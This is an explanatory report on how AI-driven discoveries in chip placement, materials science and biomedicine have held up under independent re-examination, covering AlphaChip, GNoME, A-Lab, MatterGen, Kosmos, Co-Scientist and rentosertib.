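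*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, RePlAce and a team of human designers. Simulated annealing repeatedly makes random changes and tends to keep those that help. RePlAce, an academic program, spreads components out as if they were electric charges. The human designers had refined their layouts over several weeks. In 2021 AlphaChip's developers reported in *Nature* that it could match or beat human layouts in under six hours.

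Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, disputed that AlphaChip was an advance. They found that human experts and a well-tuned version of simulated annealing generally did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that the test had been unfair. They said that Cheng and colleagues had not let AlphaChip practise on other chips before it tackled a new one, as it is meant to. They also said that the test used a twentieth as many processes to collect training experience, stopped the training too early and relied on designs for older manufacturing methods.

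By November 2025 Cheng and colleagues had repeated the test to answer these objections. They used a version of AlphaChip that Google had already trained on 20 TPU blocks, gave it about ten times as many collection processes as in the earlier test and doubled the recommended amount of training. They also added designs for a newer manufacturing method. Simulated annealing still produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, although AlphaChip did better on timing in more than half. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

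AlphaChip also needed much more computing power. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, placing one large design cost about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with simulated annealing. The difference would matter to a university researcher but hardly to Google, which could gain millions from a slightly better TPU.

Goldie and colleagues also object to the comparison with Cadence's tool, because the version used came out years after AlphaChip and might have borrowed from it. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried three versions of the tool on one design, the oldest from 2019. The 2019 version produced a layout with about 13% shorter wires than AlphaChip's but worse timing.

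Google's own evidence favours AlphaChip. In a blind test in May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts for 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p, 25 of Trillium, a later TPU, and 7 in its Axion processors. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that the wires in AlphaChip's layouts were 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts for the v5e and 6.2% shorter for Trillium. But shorter wires don't guarantee a better chip, and Cheng and colleagues found only a weak link between AlphaChip's estimates and the final quality of a layout.

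The growing use of AlphaChip is evidence of its practical worth. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to persuade the TPU team to trust its layouts, and that team would have little reason to accept worse chips to defend a paper. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips. But MediaTek combined it with other techniques, so we can't tell from its chips how much AlphaChip contributed.

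Both sides may be largely right. AlphaChip may work well on TPUs, which resemble the chips it was trained on, and less well on the designs that outsiders can test. It could also be better than Google's previous process but no better than today's best tools. The title of *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) suggests that other researchers are still trying to make reinforcement learning match human experts at this task.

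Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing its own results on the designs Cheng and colleagues used. A critic quoted in Communications of the ACM asks why it has not done so. Goldie and colleagues answer that public designs are too old to represent modern chips, and that software licences bar them from publishing comparisons with commercial tools. The licences may not rule out publication entirely, since Cadence allowed Cheng and colleagues to publish the scripts they used to run its software.

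## Materials predicted by AI and what chemists found on re-examination

A new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into use, whereas a company can install a better scheduling rule with a software update. Zhan (2026), in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* ("Will AI that looks for new materials replace scientists?"), attributes the 10-to-20-year estimate to Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society. People therefore have to judge AI-proposed materials years before any manufacturer can adopt them. Much of the best evidence so far comes from chemists who re-examined the published claims.

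A proposed material has to get through five steps. First, a calculation has to show that the compound should be stable. Chemists then have to make it, confirm that its atoms are arranged as predicted, and measure a property that someone wants. Finally, a manufacturer has to produce it reliably at a price customers will pay. Drug candidates go through a similar sequence, which ends in trials on patients.

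AI has made the first step far faster, so a large number of predictions is little evidence of progress on the other four. The chemist Jürgen Caro, whom Zhan also quotes, gives the example of metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. Chemists already have more than 100,000 of these structures. Caro says they need ways to keep the existing ones stable in damp and impure conditions more than they need another 100,000.

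### What a calculation of stability leaves out

In these calculations, a compound is stable if it cannot release energy by splitting into other compounds. To test this, researchers compute the energy per atom of every known compound of the same elements and plot it against composition. The convex hull is the lower boundary of the plot, like a string pulled tight beneath the points. Compounds on the hull are stable. A compound's height above the hull is the energy per atom it would release by turning into a mixture of compounds on the hull.

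Suppose the elements A and B each have an energy of 0, and the compound AB has an energy of −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom. The line from A to AB passes through −0.5 eV at the composition A₃B. If a newly proposed A₃B has an energy of −0.6 eV, it is stable and becomes part of the hull. If its energy is −0.45 eV, it lies 0.05 eV above the hull and could decompose into A and AB.

A compound on the hull may still be impossible to make. Its atoms may rearrange too slowly to form it, the computed energy may be wrong, or the plot may omit a more stable competitor. A material above the hull can also last, as diamond does even though graphite has a lower energy.

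Temperature causes another problem because the calculations usually describe a compound at absolute zero, with each element in its own fixed positions. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt. Chemists call this disorder, and call a crystal whose proportions can vary in this way a solid solution.

Heat favours disorder. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the mixing lowers the free energy, which determines what forms at a given temperature, by

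kT ln 2 per shared position,

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, a typical temperature for making such compounds, this is about 0.076 eV. Suppose that keeping the two elements apart saves 0.01 eV per position. The ordered version then wins at absolute zero, but the disordered one wins at anything above about −100 °C. A chemist who follows the prediction will probably get the disordered version, which may have been in the databases for decades.

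### Reading a sample of GNoME's predictions

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a system built on neural networks, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. That figure counts structures with energies below the convex hull, the threshold for stability, drawn from earlier databases. Only 384,870 of them lay on the hull once it included the new structures as well. Google DeepMind called these "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

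In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked whether GNoME's predicted compounds were novel, credible and useful. They counted a compound as novel if it was more than a trivial extension of a known one, credible if a chemist could realistically make it, and useful if there was some evidence that it did something people need. Without that evidence, they would not call it a material. They read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, an online selection of the predictions, and then picked 10 compounds at random from the full list of 384,870.

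All 10 GNoME compounds had a counterpart in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of inorganic crystals that people have made. GNoME had typically taken a familiar structure and assigned similar elements to separate positions. For example, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ has separate positions for hafnium and zirconium, which are two of the most similar elements in the periodic table and would almost certainly mix.

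Other entries were not credible, such as a compound with 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms. Many were unlikely to be useful. The full list includes 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in tiny quantities, and another 23,529 of technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up 11% of the list. Cheetham and Seshadri found no "strikingly novel compounds", though they expected that the list contained some.

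A random sample of 10 is too small to rule out tens of thousands of new structures on the list. If a quarter of the list had no known counterpart, all 10 sampled structures would still have one about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

Their symmetry check is stronger evidence because it covers the whole list. Giving similar elements separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's predictions account for about a third of the list, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Of the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks one, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. Artificial ordering is the most likely reason for such a large difference.

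In *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by every claim in its paper. It said that scientists around the world had already independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures.

The independent syntheses are good evidence that many of the predictions are credible. They are weaker evidence of GNoME's counterfactual value, because chemists who made a compound independently did not need the prediction. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports a narrower check, which compared GNoME's structures with the ICSD and found 17 that chemists had recently made.

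Despite his criticism, Cheetham told 404 Media that the method probably works quite well but has to focus on specific needs, since nobody has time to go through 2.2 million possibilities. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, pointed out that chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the 50,000 or so inorganic crystals already on record. She thought predicting those properties might be more useful than predicting more crystals.

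### How many predictions would come out disordered

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh, Margraf and colleagues (2025) estimated how common artificial ordering is. They first counted disorder in the ICSD and found it in 47% of about 220,000 crystal structures. They then trained a neural network to predict from a compound's formula whether different elements would share positions. The network was right for 90% of the compounds it had not seen, compared with 65% for always guessing "ordered".

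A later version of GNoME's list has 554,054 structures on or very near the hull. The network classed 84% of them as probably disordered, or 80% with a stricter threshold. For the Materials Project, an older database of computed compounds, the figures were 47% and 39%.

The stricter threshold wrongly flags just under 5% of ordered compounds in the ICSD. If that rate held for GNoME's list, false alarms could explain only about one percentage point of the 80%. But it may not hold, because GNoME's compounds tend to contain more elements than those the network was trained on, so Jakob and colleagues attach "a significant degree of uncertainty" to the estimate. The estimate could also be too low, because the network does not account for other kinds of disorder, such as positions that are sometimes empty.

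The network's results are fairly close to those of the chemists who examined compounds by hand. It classified 9 of Cheetham and Seshadri's 10 random compounds as disordered.

Even if the estimate is right, roughly 90,000 to 110,000 of the predictions would still be ordered. A disordered compound may also be new, and its ordered version can still give a rough idea of its properties. The estimate is more damaging to the claim that chemists who made these compounds would get the structures GNoME predicted. It also weakens other computed forecasts. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* judged that 347,833 of the 554,054 structures could be made, but its model can't handle elements that share positions. If both estimates are right, chemists could make at least two-fifths of the listed compounds but would get disordered versions.

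### A-Lab's 17 days

On the day of the GNoME announcement, a team led from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic system, A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds from 58 predicted targets in 17 days (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*). A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project and cross-checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. Models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them and took an X-ray pattern of the result. If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

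The claim depended on the X-ray patterns. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a row of peaks. The angles depend on the spacing of the atoms, and the heights of the peaks depend largely on which elements sit where. To identify a powder, chemists use Rietveld refinement. They calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce, then adjust the structure's dimensions, atomic positions and other details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

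A good match to the X-ray diffraction pattern does not prove that a proposed structure is right, because different structures can produce almost the same pattern. Elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays about equally, so the pattern may not show whether they are ordered. A mixture of known compounds can also resemble a new one. Leeman, Liu and colleagues therefore argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that anyone who claims a new material must show that known ones cannot explain the pattern equally well. They extracted the data from A-Lab's published graphs and refitted many of the patterns.

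Leeman and colleagues discuss 43 compounds in their critique, two more than A-Lab made by itself. The extra two succeeded only after people reground the powders and heated them further. In 7 of the 43, the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues looked for four kinds of error in the other 36.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
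| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the elements are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these errors, and only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of A-Lab's products was new when the paper appeared.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two materials that needed human help, shows how the chemists reasoned. The predicted structure keeps magnesium and nickel apart, which would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees in the X-ray pattern, and the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are also known to mix in any proportion. As the share of nickel rises, the edge of the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure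 nickel oxide. A-Lab's product measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. A-Lab had almost certainly made a solid solution that chemists have studied for years.

Five other products were probably disordered lead compounds that chemists had already described in the 1980s. These compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

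### What the A-Lab team corrected

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 to an early version of the criticism. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented further data to show that A-Lab had made the compounds it reported. He accepted that a human could fit the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

By January 2026, *Nature* had published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40, while the other four were inconclusive. These 36 differ from the 36 in the critique, which include the two that needed human help.

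The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) no longer has the word "novel" in its title. Under its new definition, a synthesis is successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. This resolves much of the dispute. Both sides can now agree that A-Lab made a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which is a success under the corrected definition even though the critics consider it a known compound.

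The two groups still disagree about the quality of the evidence. Leeman and colleagues found that mixtures of known compounds could explain several of the 36 patterns. Szymanski and colleagues say that none of the 36 can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, and reviewers checked this analysis. Chemists could settle the remaining cases by making purer samples and measuring their composition directly, which is standard practice for a new compound.

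The corrected paper is still useful evidence about automated synthesis. A-Lab had no recipes for its targets, so making even known compounds was a real test. It tried 353 recipes, of which 30% worked. For nine targets it improved on its first recipes by learning from the results, including six for which the first recipes had produced none of the target. One of the nine was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound in which the critics found no error. A-Lab raised its yield by about 70% by finding a route that avoided two intermediate products, which had been using up most of the energy that drives the reaction.

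Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between a compound's computed stability and whether A-Lab could make it. All 57 targets were on or very near the hull, so the calculation may still be good at ruling out compounds that cannot be made. Of the 17 failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and a stability calculation does not include reaction speed. At least one other failure seems to have been a false prediction. Attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ kept producing LaMnO₃, a common compound that the calculations wrongly show as highly unstable.

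### MatterGen's showcase compound

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in January 2025, addresses one of Cheetham's complaints about GNoME. A user specifies a property, and MatterGen generates crystals that should have it. Tian Xie, who led the work, told *Nature* that this was much more efficient than creating millions of candidates by brute force.

To show that MatterGen worked, the team made one of the compounds it proposed, an oxide of tantalum and chromium with the formula TaCr₂O₆. The team reported that the product was disordered. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that it was also not new, because it has the same structure as a compound with equal parts tantalum and chromium that chemists first described in 1971. That compound was in the data Microsoft used to check for novelty, and MatterGen's training data contained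 three ordered versions of it. In the database files, the old and new structures look different until one is rotated by 90 degrees.

Juelsholt also refitted Microsoft's X-ray pattern. The original analysis assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions. With realistic vibrations, tantalum accounted for 43% of the metal atoms, closer to the 50% in the known compound than to the 33% in the one MatterGen generated. Juelsholt concedes that this figure could also be wrong, because Microsoft did not describe its instrument in enough detail.

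Nobody seems to have reported an oxide with the exact proportions of TaCr₂O₆, so whether it is new depends on how "new" is defined. Tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of such oxides, so it is always possible to predict a composition in the series that no one has made. Juelsholt would count such a composition as a discovery if the series were unexpected or if the exact proportions improved a property.

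The second condition can be checked because Microsoft measured how strongly its product resists compression. The product measured 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the compound known since 1971. MatterGen therefore proposed a material that chemists could roughly make and that had the kind of property requested, but a better version was already known. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review of the field, treats the case as a sign that disorder remains difficult for such models.

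However, this is only one compound. Juelsholt looked for other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions and found only some iron oxides, which Microsoft's team had already said were probably ordered versions of disordered compounds.

### The materials laboratory study that MIT disowned

For a few months, one study seemed to provide evidence about the later steps, up to finished products. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described an AI tool for designing materials at a large American company. The company had supposedly given the tool to 1,018 scientists in stages, which would have allowed a fair comparison between those who had it and those still waiting. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials,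 filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data, or in the research itself, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. It did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy. By then the paper had been widely reported and cited. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised it in the press before raising concerns about it with the university. They said they were speaking publicly because the preprint was influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

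Forecasts that used the 44% figure should now drop it, but not replace it with zero, because a study without reliable data is not evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists.

Outsiders could not easily check the study because it did not name the company or release the data. A-Lab and MatterGen had published their X-ray patterns, so critics could refit them and show exactly where they disagreed. Re-examination narrowed both projects' claims, but readers can still use the claims that remain.

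### Results reported in 2026

The number of predictions has kept growing. Zhan reports that in July 2026 an AI agent called ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystal structures and proposed 68,000 as possible superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. A-Lab tried to make 57 target materials in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 55 years to try making all 68,000, before anyone tested whether they superconduct.

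A property correctly predicted for an ordered crystal can be absent if the real crystal is disordered. Jakob and colleagues mention LiMoN₂, which a large computer search identified as a promising superconductor. The team that ran the search later found that disorder in the real material suppresses its superconductivity.

Discovered Materials, a company that looks for new materials for computer chips, has tested whether general-purpose AI models can do better. Its *Material Discovery Bench* asks them to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help to cool stacked chips. The seven models it lists found between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run, judged by calculation alone. Only one of these materials, proposed by GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible route for making it. The company is trying to make the candidates in its laboratory. Stronger models have come out since, but these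 results show the same gap between computed and makeable materials that GNoME's critics described.

Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, now often search for better recipes instead of new crystals. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for faster and more selective ways to make industrial chemicals. This work avoids much of the argument about novelty because researchers can measure a catalyst's speed and selectivity directly, and a chemical company will care about them whether or not the catalyst's structure is new.

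Wang Haozhe's group at Duke University used AI to choose the conditions for growing a semiconductor only a few atoms thick. The model combined published recipes with the limits of the laboratory's equipment. Sun (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* ("A materials scientist who dares to hand the laboratory to AI"), reports that the material grew at the first attempt, although students had expected months of trial and error. We can't reliably calculate a speed-up from the students' expectation because no second group did the same work without AI. Wang also stresses that people remained essential throughout.

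Materials scientists disagree about how much AI has changed their field. A professor at Northwestern University told Zhan that developing an alloy, which once took about 20 years, might now take between six months and three years. But Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, said he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in five or six years of intense activity. In 2011 the United States set out to use computing to halve the time and cost of developing materials, and China later adopted the same goal, but Zhang says the world has still not generally achieved it.

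New materials normally take 10 to 20 years to develop, so the lack of a product by 2026 is weak evidence against the predictions GNoME made in 2023. Measured properties are a better early test because a chemist with a pure sample can often obtain them within weeks. By that test, MatterGen's compound is a modest success and LiMoN₂ is a failure, while almost all of GNoME's list remains untested.

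## AI hypotheses and drugs in laboratory tests and clinical trials

Finding out whether an idea about a disease is right can take years, far longer than measuring a new material. Cells contain thousands of interacting parts, so it is easy to write a plausible explanation for almost any pattern in the data. The easiest test is a null comparison, which shows how often chance would produce a pattern as strong. Ideas that pass go on to experiments in cells or animals, which other laboratories should be able to repeat. A drug must also go through three phases of trials in people, which usually take most of a decade.

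Scientists can also rate hypotheses without testing them, although a high rating doesn't make a hypothesis true. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited paper authors to give such ratings for *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*.

### How accurate are Kosmos's reports?

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a research goal. For up to 12 hours it analyses the data, searches the literature and chooses its next tasks, then writes three or four reports. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in a report cites either a paper or the code that supports it.

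In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy by asking independent scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. Without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, the scientists ran their own analyses or literature searches and marked each statement as supported or refuted. The counts below are inferred from the percentages the developers published.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
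|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The average report therefore contained 34 statements, about seven of them wrong. Errors were most common in synthesis statements, where Kosmos interprets its results in light of the literature and where a new hypothesis is most likely to appear. The sample included only 19 of these statements, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%.

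Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did the equivalent of 6.1 months of their own research. The developers estimated 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. Both figures measure effort, and a person who spent six months on the same work might well have dropped some of the analyses early. A run full of wrong conclusions would score just as highly on the developers' measure.

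The developers also highlight seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings people had already made. In one, Kosmos received unpublished measurements from the brains of cooled mice and concluded, as the original team had, that cooling mainly changed how cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The two analyses agreed almost perfectly on the size of the changes, but both averaged the same measurements, so this mostly shows that Kosmos did the arithmetic correctly. The shared interpretation is more impressive. Kosmos also tried to rule out a rival explanation, but the developers say the data could not show whether it was correct.

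### What random genes can predict

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation by rebuilding each analysis and then repeating it with thousands of randomly chosen genes. If random genes predict an outcome as well as the ones Kosmos named, the data don't support choosing Kosmos's genes over others. The chemists who re-examined A-Lab's X-ray patterns made a similar check, asking whether known compounds would fit the patterns equally well.

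The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps damaged cells stop dividing or die. Nusrat and Nusrat ranked four cell lines by repair-gene activity and by p53 response, and found a correlation of −0.40 between the rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Kosmos had predicted a positive correlation. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative.

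That figure is so high because four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways. If all 24 are equally likely, the chances are as follows.

| Correlation, in either direction | Rankings that reach it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or stronger | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| 0.8 or stronger | 8 of 24 | 33% |
| Exactly 1 | 2 of 24 | 8% |

With only four cell lines, a correlation of 0.8 would turn up by chance a third of the time, and even a perfect correlation would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. This test therefore could not have supported the hypothesis, however plausible the biological explanation.

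The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before radiation would predict how 16 breast cancer cell lines responded to it. OGT failed because 34% of random genes matched its correlation of 0.23. The auditors grouped the responding genes themselves, and differences from Kosmos's grouping may explain part of this failure. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat call the CDO1 result a well-supported discovery.

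That verdict depends on how Kosmos chose CDO1. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and if 0.39% of them do as well as CDO1, that is nearly 80 genes. A system that scanned them all for the best correlation would almost certainly find one this good. If Kosmos instead picked CDO1 mainly because of what the literature says about metabolism and stress, as the auditors think possible, the result means much more. A fresh set of cell lines would help settle this, but the audit used the same data as Kosmos.

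The third hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes would predict how soon prostate cancer returned after treatment. In 248 patients, each one-unit increase in this score was associated with 2.46 times the risk of recurrence, and a standard test found that chance alone would produce such a link about 7 times in 1,000. Many researchers would publish that result, but 37% of random 12-gene signatures had an effect at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the signature partly tracks how fast cells divide. So many genes are linked to cell division that a random handful will often predict how a cancer progresses.

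The signature did better on another measure. In pairs of patients, it correctly identified whose cancer would return first 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1.7% of random signatures did as well. The results may differ because the risk per unit depends on how widely a score varies between patients. A random signature with a narrow range can therefore show a large effect per unit and still rank patients badly. The auditors judged the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

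Three hypotheses from one field are too few to estimate Kosmos's error rate. The audit is more useful as a method, because its null comparison takes little computing and no laboratory work. AI systems could run such a comparison on every hypothesis before reporting it.

### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The best-known AI hypothesis in biology concerns a problem that researchers had already solved. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They spread with the help of phages, viruses that inject DNA into bacteria through a tail. Most phages infect only one species or strain, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species. After years of work, the team found that a cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but no tail, and that it can attach to tails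 from many different phages, which allows it to enter different species of bacteria.

Before publishing, the team put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several copies of a language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the top one was that the shells interact with a wide range of phage tails. Penadés asked Google whether it had seen his results, and Google said it had not. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team chose a solved problem because they could compare the answer with experiments immediately, whereas a new hypothesis can take decades to validate.

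The main objection is that earlier papers already contained much of the answer. The team's laboratory study, *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, 2025), notes as background that cf-PICIs make their own shells and need only phage tails to transfer. Anyone who knows this and wonders how cf-PICIs reach new species might well think of tails from other phages. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received the team's research question, introduction and list of references. People who knew the answer wrote this material, so it may have pointed towards the answer without containing it.

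The system's defenders can reply that specialists had the same papers and did not see the answer straight away. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, reports that other leading AI models failed to produce the right hypothesis when the researchers tested them, so access to the literature was not enough by itself. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing quoted by Horizons, is not surprised that AI can create new knowledge by combining existing information. She is more concerned that the study gives few technical details and that scientists could not easily repeat it without Google.

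The co-scientist made a useful connection that experts had taken a long time to make, but experts had framed the question well. Similarly, in Vassilevska Williams's experiment with 3SUM, public models found the algorithm once she gave them the right notes and papers. Neither case shows how often an AI system succeeds when nobody knows whether an answer exists.

Headlines compared the AI system's two days with the team's ten years, but those years included the experiments that proved the mechanism. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports the researchers' view that they would still have needed experiments, but that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. They would have saved that time only if they had believed the hypothesis. The system also offered four others, and a laboratory that didn't already know the answer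 might have tested some of those first.

### Cells in a dish and patients

In May 2026, *Nature* published a fuller account of the system, now called Co-Scientist, with laboratory tests of hypotheses that Google's researchers did not already know to be true or false. Most of these were simple claims that an existing drug might treat another disease, as Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out.

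Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used the AI system to suggest drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked five of its 30 top-ranked drugs to test, and three of the five slowed or killed leukaemia cells. In a separate attempt, Co-Scientist had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease. Specialists picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

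Four successes out of eight are hard to interpret without a null comparison, because many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish. As with the genes, a reader would need to know how many drugs chosen by a specialist alone, or at random from existing cancer drugs, would have done the same.

The KIRA6 result also shows why a positive test in cells must be followed by further tests. The table gives the concentration that halved the cells' viability, so a lower number means a more sensitive cell line.

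| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Not this leukaemia (control) | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to the drug as the control cells, which is desirable in a treatment. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 cells were five to ten times less sensitive than the control, so a dose strong enough to treat those leukaemias might harm other cells first. The drug could help some patients if doctors could identify them.

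Binimetinib, one of the three drugs that worked in the first attempt, acted on three of the four leukaemia lines at very low concentrations. But in an earlier Phase 2 trial it had done little for patients with certain mutations whose leukaemia had resisted many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients, for whom it might work better. In a later analysis the system also recommended it for frail, heavily treated patients, a group similar to those in the trial, because it interacts less with their antifungal medicines. Gottweis and colleagues call the validation preliminary and list reasons why a drug that works in cells can fail in people, such as poor absorption and cancer cells that become resistant.

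The work on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, at least compared the system's choices with a human's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested three drug targets suggested by the system on small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the targets reduced scarring, while a drug against the third was too toxic. Peltz also chose two targets himself that had more support in the literature, and neither worked.

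Two of the AI's three choices worked and neither of the other two did, which is encouraging but could easily be luck. If exactly two of the five choices work, assigning them at random would give the AI both 30% of the time. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved for a cancer. According to Dolan, Peltz found about 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis and only two that had tested vorinostat against it, so the idea was not quite new, but almost everyone had overlooked it. His group is now testing whether the drug can reduce existing scarring, which is what most patients would need.

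### Rentosertib's path through the phases

Rentosertib has advanced further in testing than any of these. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs gradually scar and patients lose the ability to breathe.

Each trial phase has a different purpose. In Phase 1, researchers give a drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses are safe. In Phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in patients and choose a dose. In Phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, normally enough to show whether the benefit is real and outweighs the harm.

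*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports the results of rentosertib's Phase 2a trial. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient received. The main measure was safety. In the three dose groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

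The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres is large for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines.

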